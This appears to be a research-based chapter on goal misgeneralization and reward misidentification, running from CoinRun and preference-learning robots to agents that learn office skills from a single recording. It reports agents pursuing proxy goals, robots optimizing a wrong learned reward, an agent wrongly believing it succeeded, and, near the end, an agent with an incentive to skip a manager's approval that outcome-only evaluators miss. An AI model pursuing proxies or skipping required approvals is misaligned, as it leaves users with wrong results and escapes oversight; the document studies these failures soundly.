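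In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on such levels and then placed the coin at random. The agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent often got the coin anyway, because the coin was in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent picked up the coin in 59 percent of the randomized levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment and found that the agent's score hardly changed when they made the coin invisible. This is good evidence that it was hitting the coin by accident.

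Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, which greatly reduced the problem. This happened even though the incentive to seek the coin was small. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in 41 percent of those levels, it loses at most about 0.8 percent of its average reward. In Shah and colleagues' version, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere in a level.

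Two parts of the CoinRun agent's network may have learned different wrong goals. The part that estimated future reward gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. The part that chose actions had learned to go right instead. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

In another of their tests, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The training reward fit either choice equally well, so the agent's preference for color over shape must have come from the network and the way it learned.

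The sphere agent and the CoinRun agent both learned from reward, so neither shows a failure of behavioral cloning. The reward was correct in every situation they met, but their evidence about the goal was ambiguous, as the window learner's was. A correct reward function doesn't remove that ambiguity if training never includes a situation in which pursuing the two goals earns different rewards.

Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization only if the agent can still pursue the intended goal in the new situation, or could quickly learn to. When they turned the sphere agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map. This was a loss of ability, so the case didn't count. The definition concerns only behavior, so the agent doesn't need an explicit representation of a goal.

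### A reward that judges well and guides badly

The reward itself can also be wrong if a program has to learn it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of attempts at a task. The standard method looks for a reward function $r$ that makes the recorded choices likely, assuming that

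$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}},$$

where $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the total rewards of the two attempts. In practice, people usually make the comparisons. Here, a program made them using the task's true reward, so human error cannot explain the results.

The researchers used about 52,000 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

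| Task | New comparisons the learned reward got right | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost all the attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from in front. The learned reward therefore favored moving the spoon further in that direction, rather than closer to the mouth. For example, if the reward is minus the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, a spoon 30 centimeters in front scores −30, one at the mouth scores 0, and one 20 centimeters behind it scores +20. This reward ranks nearly every recorded attempt correctly, but a robot maximizing it would move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

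Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*. The policies trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than the successful policies did, so the robots had successfully learned the wrong task. Checking the reward against more comparisons of the same kind would not have revealed this, because the robot's behavior went outside the range of those attempts only when it began optimizing the reward. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the arm's joint angles, helped a great deal in the reaching task.

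*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats such errors as causal confusion in the reward rather than in the policy. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had a correct reward but learned a policy for a different goal.

### Training for the worst case

A developer who knows that the coin's position is the problem can move the coin. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues looked for a training method that finds such situations by itself.

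Let $V(\pi,\theta)$ be the average score of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the intended goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. A *proxy* is another goal, such as going right, that usually leads to the same behavior. A level is *distinguishing* if a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly can fall more than some amount $C$ short of the best possible score. In all other levels, any policy that pursues the proxy perfectly also gets the best possible score. The share of levels that are distinguishing is $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ in use, with $\beta > \alpha$.

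Ordinary training maximizes the average score over the training levels but never finds the best policy exactly. Suppose it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in most levels and at most 1 in the distinguishing ones, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training may stop at this policy, which can then lose more than $\beta C$ on average in use. With $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ both at 1 percent, $C$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 90 percent, a policy that loses at most 1 percent of the maximum score in training can lose more than 45 percent in use.

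The alternative uses *regret*, the gap between the best possible score in a level and the score the policy gets there. Imagine an adversary that looks at each policy and picks the levels where its regret is greatest. Training looks for the policy that does best against this adversary:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}\Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)\Big].$$

If the policy can see which level it is in, some policy does as well as possible in every level and so has zero regret. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum in worst-case regret therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ in any level, and on average over any mixture of levels. A policy that ignored the coin could not meet this bound, because the adversary would keep choosing levels with the coin elsewhere. The adversary has to choose levels for high regret and not just low scores, because otherwise it could fill the training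 with levels that no policy can solve, which would teach the agent nothing about the goal.

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and the reward must be correct in those levels. For the sphere agent, they would have to include levels with bad partners. The guarantee would also be weaker, because the agent can't see the correct order and even the best policy may lose points while finding it.

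### Finding the levels that matter

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated mazes. The last column shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be for ordinary training to produce an agent that pursued the intended goal.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
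| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

So the 2 percent share of distinguishing levels that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. Regret-based training usually worked even when distinguishing levels were rarer, and in the first maze every version of it succeeded when they made up 1 percent of the levels.

One version kept a store of levels where the agent's regret seemed high and trained on them repeatedly. Another also made small changes to those levels to create new ones. When distinguishing levels were extremely rare, the first version hardly ever came across one to store. In the main experiments, the second version's changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so it had to find its first ones the same way. In a further test where changes could create distinguishing levels, training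 could succeed even if it started with none.

The adversary also needs the best possible score in each level. The practical method estimated this as the highest score the agent had ever achieved there. Suppose the best possible score is 3, but the agent has always scored 1. Its estimated regret is then 0, although its true regret is 2, and the adversary passes over the level. With this estimate, the version that changed levels did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests. When the researchers gave it the exact best scores, it succeeded in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000. Calculating the best score is easy in a small maze but would be much harder for most real tasks.

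### Language models and leftover goals

A language model can pick up an unintended goal from a few examples in its prompt. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, such as $x + y - 3$, in which the computer asked for the unknown values before giving the answer. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked for $6 + 2$, it first asked what 6 was, although the prompt said to give the answer once all values were known. The examples fit both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first". This is the same ambiguity that arises when an agent learns from reward instead of demonstrations.

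With larger models, it can be hard to tell whether the model learned the wrong goal or the reward was faulty. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then done the same with harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so some of them might have rewarded this answer.

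*Technical Report* (2025) studies a related problem called *goal drift*, in which an earlier goal still affects an agent's behavior after the goal has changed. Language models managed simulated share portfolios with goals such as raising profits or cutting emissions. When the goal had switched during the run and a model no longer named the right one at the end, it almost always described a mixture of the two. Unlike the sphere agent, these models had been clearly told both goals.

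Monitoring each step may not reveal a wrong goal. Each of the sphere agent's moves, for example, was a good way to follow its partner, even though following was the wrong goal. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that models trained to score individual reasoning steps catch errors, mainly in mathematics, but that this doesn't show they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task.

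### Is a skilled follower worse than a clumsy one?

Skill increases whatever effect the goal has. Suppose one follower reaches 20 spheres in the time it takes a clumsier one to reach the first five, and a third player doesn't move. The scoring rules give these totals:

| Player | With a partner that is always right | With a partner that is always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled follower | 20 | −18 |
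| Clumsy follower | 5 | −3 |
| Stays still | 0 | 0 |

Improving the agent's navigation would therefore lower its score with a bad partner. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about agents that plan. A more accurate model of the world normally helps an agent, but an agent with the wrong goal will use that model to plan more effectively for that goal.

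Incompetence can be worse than a wrong goal. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin at worst missed the coin, and it often got it by accident. An agent that kept falling into lava would have got it less often. Similarly, a cloned driver that cannot correct its steering may do more harm than a competent one that takes its passengers to the wrong address. The damage from a wrong goal depends on whether it leads the agent into harmful situations or only away from useful ones.

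The outcome also depends on whether the agent can recover. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down and kept learning throughout. While it was clumsy, getting better at chopping always earned it more points. Once it was skilled, it cut down every tree in most of its simulated worlds and earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave some standing, but only because new trees occasionally appeared on empty land. When the researchers stopped this regrowth, the agent still cut down all the trees, and they never came back.

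## Agents shown a single recording of a task

An agent that learns an office task from one screen recording has only one example, in which everything went well, whereas the tree-chopping agent kept learning. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released features that turn a single recording into a *skill*, a set of written instructions that an AI agent can load whenever a similar task comes up.

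### What the companies record

OpenAI announced its feature on June 18, 2026, in a post that Times of AI reproduces. The user asks OpenAI's agent, Codex, to start recording and then does the task on a Mac. According to OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, Codex observes the user's actions and the window's contents, then drafts a skill that covers when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to check the result. OpenAI's instructions do not mention voice or how long the company keeps the recording.

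Anthropic's version also runs on a Mac, in a part of the Claude app called Cowork. According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, it captures a video of the screen, clicks, typing and, unless the user mutes the microphone, voice. A recording can last about ten minutes. Claude then proposes a skill, which the user can read before saving. Anthropic does not retain the video or audio, but a set of screenshots stays with the task until the user deletes it.

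With Record & Replay, Codex uses the skill as background for the new task and doesn't have to repeat the user's actions. It can use a browser or a plug-in where the user clicked through a desktop program, which psychologists would call emulation. Neither company gives success rates, so the evidence on how well agents use a recording comes from research systems.

### Adding a contact by replay

Li (2026), in *PreAct*, built a system that stays close to the recorded actions. The recording is of an agent's own work. The first time the agent succeeds at a task, a language model turns the run into a small program, and PreAct runs that program when the task comes up again. One of the tasks, from a set of phone tests, was to create a contact for Emilia Gonzalez with a given number. The program for it does the following:

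1. It opens the contacts app, checks that the button for a new contact is visible, and presses it.
2. It types the first name, the last name and the phone number, checking before each entry that the right field is on the screen.
3. It checks that the phone-type selector shows "Mobile", and clicks it.
4. It checks that the Save button is visible, and presses it.

The names and the number are parameters, so the same program can add anyone. If a check fails, the full agent takes over from the current screen. As long as the checks succeed, no language model has to run. On a set of website tasks, the replays were 8.5 to 13 times as fast as solving the task from scratch.

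The checks are fairly weak. After typing the first name, the program checks for the last-name field but not whether the first name was entered. Li found that a program for this task could run to the end and press Save without creating a contact. PreAct therefore resets the phone, runs each new program again, and keeps it only if the benchmark's own scoring program confirms that the task is done. To measure the effect of this test, Li ran each set of tasks twice, with and without it, and counted how many more or fewer tasks PreAct solved the second time.

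| Tasks | Change with the test | Change without the test |
|---|---|---|
| 15 on a phone | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| 6 on a desktop computer | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| 12 on a website | −4.0 | −5.75 |

The test was worth between 1.75 and 2.6 tasks. Without it, PreAct got worse with experience, because it kept reusing programs that didn't work.

The website tasks involved finding information, such as the best-selling product of a given year, and about 83 percent of the programs failed the test. PreAct then had nothing to replay and at first stopped without completing the task. When Li let the agent solve those tasks afresh, the loss fell from 4.0 tasks to 1.0, about the same as for an older system that replays actions without checking the screen and calls the agent when a replay fails. Li measured the speedup on this same website, but it applies only when a replay runs. Because most programs failed, the average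 task there would have sped up much less.

Testing a program also adds 162 percent to the time taken by the original solution on the phone and 217 percent on the desktop. If a replay takes a tenth as long as a fresh attempt, PreAct saves time overall from the second repetition on the phone and from the third on the desktop.

A bigger problem is that the test repeats the task. This is harmless on a phone that resets itself, but a real user would end up with two entries for Emilia Gonzalez, or two payments. Li acknowledges this and suggests checking the result without repeating the task, or practicing in a sandbox. A real user also has no scoring program to check whether the task is done.

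### Adding a contact by subtasks

*UI-Mate* (Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, 2026) keeps less of the recording. A model describes each recorded action in words, including what its target looks like but not where it was on the screen. The model then groups the actions into subtasks, each with a goal and a test for completion. For adding a new contact, the subtasks might be to open a blank form (complete when an empty name field is visible), enter the details (complete when the form shows the requested name and number) and save (complete when the contact appears in the list).

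When the agent runs, it sees the whole checklist but the detailed steps of only the current subtask. It looks at a fresh screenshot before each decision, chooses its own action, and moves to the next subtask when the screen meets the test. If the screen differs from the recording, the agent is supposed to follow the screen. Suppose an update merges the two name fields into one. PreAct's check for a first-name field would fail and it would have to call the full agent, while UI-Mate could type the whole name into the new field and continue. The drawback is that UI-Mate calls a large model for every decision. In one profiled run, a typical step took about three seconds.

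The developers worried that the model would learn to copy the next recorded step without looking at the screen, much as a robot can infer its task from the camera view and ignore the instruction. So they trained it on some recordings that contradicted the screen or were unrelated to the task. They also left small actions, such as scrolling and closing pop-ups, out of the recordings that did fit, so the model had to work those out from the screenshot.

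The agent UI-Mate attempted 33 office tasks that each involved three to five applications. With a recording, strict success, which requires every part of the final result to be right, rose from 17.2 to 35.4 percent. Average progress, which gives partial credit, rose from 67.9 to 81.1 percent. The agent also took more steps with a recording, 216 on average instead of 173, because without one it often stopped after doing only part of the job.

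Each of these recordings showed the same task that UI-Mate then had to do. A stronger agent made the recordings, and human annotators removed detours such as recovering from mistakes. The result shows that UI-Mate can use a clean example of the same task, but not that it can tell useful steps from useless ones or work out which details should change next time.

The developers also collected human recordings for 45 tasks in which the recorded task was related to the new one but had different names, values and starting conditions. People who record a skill need the agent to handle such differences, but there is no overall result for these tasks yet. In a pilot with ten of them, recordings helped on balance, but the developers considered the results too unstable for a main claim. The benefit also depended on repeating the recorded segment once for each item in the new task. If the recording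 showed one contact and the new task had four, the agent received a workflow that already contained four rounds. Working out that the steps should repeat for every item is part of inferring the goal, so the agent had less to infer in the pilot than it would in ordinary use.

PreAct has a similar gap. Li built programs from six desktop tasks and made them available for 30 others. The agent solved about 56 percent of the new tasks, compared with 67 percent in a single run without the programs. It sometimes picked a program for the wrong application because the descriptions shared a few words, and then wasted time on steps that didn't fit.

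### Was "Mobile" a rule?

A learner with one recording has to decide which details are specific to Emilia Gonzalez and which apply to every contact. The name and number are easy to classify because the request mentions both and they differ from person to person. The request didn't mention the type of phone. PreAct turned the typed values into parameters but left the click on "Mobile" fixed, so it will click "Mobile" for every contact.

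If a person had made the recording, they might have chosen "Mobile" for any of at least three reasons, and which reason it was matters when the next contact has an office landline.

| Why the user chose "Mobile" | What the user would want for an office landline |
|---|---|
| Rule: the company's texting software reads only the "Mobile" field, so every number goes there | "Mobile" |
| Fact: Emilia's number is a mobile number | "Work" |
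| Habit: "Mobile" is what the form offers, and the user doesn't care | Either |

In Li's program, the click may have done nothing. The check before it looks for the word "Mobile" on the selector, so the form was apparently already set to "Mobile". If so, PreAct has kept a useless step, as the children did with the puzzle box.

PreAct's test can't distinguish between these reasons for choosing "Mobile", because it repeats the task of adding Emilia and "Mobile" is acceptable both times. UI-Mate's 33 tasks would not reveal a wrong guess either, because any detail that was right in the recording was also right in the test. The phone type is a confounded feature here, like the window above the sink.

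A second recording helps only if it differs from the first in a relevant way. If the next contact also has a mobile number, all three explanations predict the same click. If 80 percent of the user's contacts have mobile numbers, there is a 51 percent chance that three more recordings will all show mobile numbers and fail to distinguish the explanations. One recording with a landline would be much more useful. If the user picks "Work", the choice depends on the number. If the user picks "Mobile" again, it is either a rule or a habit. A form that starts on "Home" would distinguish those two, because someone following the rule would change it to "Mobile". When a new recording overlaps a skill the user already has, Anthropic's Claude proposes changes to that skill.

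Narration is a quicker way to convey the reason for an action. A user who selects "Mobile" for a contact's phone number might say "she gave me her cell number" or "we put everybody under Mobile", and each implies a different rule for the next contact. Anthropic recommends talking during the recording because a screen doesn't show why the user skipped a step or how they chose between two options. OpenAI advises users to say beforehand which inputs might vary, and to add hidden preferences afterwards, including field defaults and decision points. Both approaches depend on the user noticing that there was a choice. People who pick "Mobile" out of habit are the least likely to mention it, although they could still spot a line about it when they read the draft skill.

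The agent could also ask whether it should always choose "Mobile" or match the type of number. This takes a few seconds and doesn't rely on the user to foresee the problem. An agent that kept all three explanations in mind could wait to ask until the first landline, because they all lead to the same choice for mobile numbers. That would spare the user questions about details that never matter, but the agent would have to remember that "Mobile" was a guess. A skill that only lists "select Mobile" as a step doesn't show that this step is less certain than "press Save".

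### One video for a robot

A robot that watches a person is even less able to simply replay the recording. In August 2026 the robotics company Skild AI presented S1, a model that takes a video of a task as its prompt and needs no further training. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* reports that in the company's own tests, S1 succeeded at 66 percent of the steps in tasks it had never seen, compared with 9 percent for a version trained on the same data but prompted with language. Skild estimates that one video was as useful as about 380 training demonstrations of the new task, but the language version overtook S1 when trained on 2,000 demonstrations, reaching 86 percent.

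The 66 percent is an average over steps, and people intervened after failures so that later steps could be scored. The share of whole tasks that S1 would finish alone can't be higher than 66 percent and is probably much lower. If each step failed independently, the robot would complete ten in a row less than 2 percent of the time. The comparison with language mostly shows how much a sentence leaves out. A video of someone potting a plant shows the order of the steps and how to hold the tools, and a robot could use all of that without inferring what the person wanted.

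Some of Skild's examples look like goal inference. When a demonstrator used a watering can and the robot had only a cup of water, the robot watered the plant from the cup. When a demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, the robot did the same step with a controlled movement, rather like Meltzoff's 18-month-olds, who completed actions that the adult had failed to complete. But Skild chose which examples to show. In its measured tests, S1 coped well when objects had been moved or swapped for others with the same use, but did much worse when half of the actions needed the opposite arm from the one in the video.

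Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, measured this kind of substitution more systematically, with older and smaller models than S1. Their test has four levels, which climb the scale from movements to purposes:

- The robot's scene matches the video, so the same movement works.
- The objects are in different places.
- The objects look different or have a different shape, but are of the same kind.
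- The robot has to reach the same end with a different kind of object, for instance by filling a cup from a tap instead of a teapot.

On real robots, four models trained on ten robot demonstrations of each task averaged 42 percent success on each of the first two levels, 39 percent on the third and 29 percent on the fourth. The best model's success rate fell from 56 percent on the third level to 29 percent on the fourth. The flexibility these models appear to have is therefore mostly an ability to handle changes in where things are and what they look like.

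A general-purpose model may handle the last kind of change better, since it has already learned what taps and teapots are for. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-Policy, a system that connects GPT-6 Astra to robot arms without training the model for the purpose. After one video of a person doing the task, the robot picked up a red towel in two of three attempts and a notebook in two of three. Without the video, it failed all six attempts. The difference is promising, but the trials were very few, and they do not yet show what the model would do if it had to use a different kind of object.

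Even with the video, the system took 19 minutes on average to pick up the towel, and its two arms repeatedly collided. A model can infer what a person was trying to do and still be unable to produce the movements needed to do it. For unscrewing a bottle cap, a video of a robot doing the task raised success from none of three attempts to two, and adding the robot's recorded movements raised it to three. Those movements specified how to tilt the grippers between video frames, which the model would otherwise have had to guess.

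### Steps that matter and steps that don't

In one of UI-Mate's case studies, an agent had to give a computer game character a particular bullet. Without a recording, the agent found the right bullet but attached it to only one copy of the character, in one level of the game. The recording showed someone editing the character's reusable template instead. The two operations look nearly the same on the screen, and the agent believed it had succeeded. Someone who inferred only "give the character this bullet" would have no reason to prefer the template, so the specific steps in the recording conveyed part of the goal.

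Another task was to fill in a visa application from several documents. In the recording, the demonstrator enlarged the documents, moved the important fields into view and compared the figures before submitting. Given this recording, the agent noticed that a certificate for $12,000 fell short of the required $18,000 and found the right one. The agent had to compare the figures, but it didn't have to enlarge the window in the same way or read the documents in the same order.

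On 30 general desktop tasks, a recording of the same task raised UI-Mate's average score from 40.3 to 65.8 percent, but lowered its score on four of them. The Tencent team suggests that the agent misapplied the recorded procedure or followed it when the screen required a different action.

To judge whether a recorded step matters, it helps to ask what would change if the agent reached the result without it. Opening the contacts app from a menu instead of the home screen changes nothing, and neither does leaving out a pop-up that happened to appear during the recording. Those steps are detours whenever a shorter way exists. A required format, however, is part of the result. If the accounts department accepts only dates written as 2026-06-18, an agent that types "June 18" has not finished the task, whichever route it took. The agent can at least check a format by looking at its output.

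Approvals are harder, because an expense report filed without the manager's approval may look identical to an approved one. An agent that infers the goal "get this report filed" has a reason to skip the approval, since it adds a delay and doesn't visibly change the report. UI-Mate's evaluators usually wouldn't penalize the omission, because they score the final state of the applications rather than the steps taken, and they detect a missing approval only if someone wrote a check for it.

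One answer is to require the user's approval before the agent takes such steps. *Syll* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source agent that also learns skills from recordings. Before it sends a file, changes an account or overwrites data, it has to show the user what it proposes and wait for approval. This requirement is built into the software, not the recorded skill, so it applies even if the person in the recording clicked straight through. It protects the user running the agent, but it does not supply the manager's approval. For that, the skill has to specify that clicking "Send to manager" is required, which one recording cannot show.
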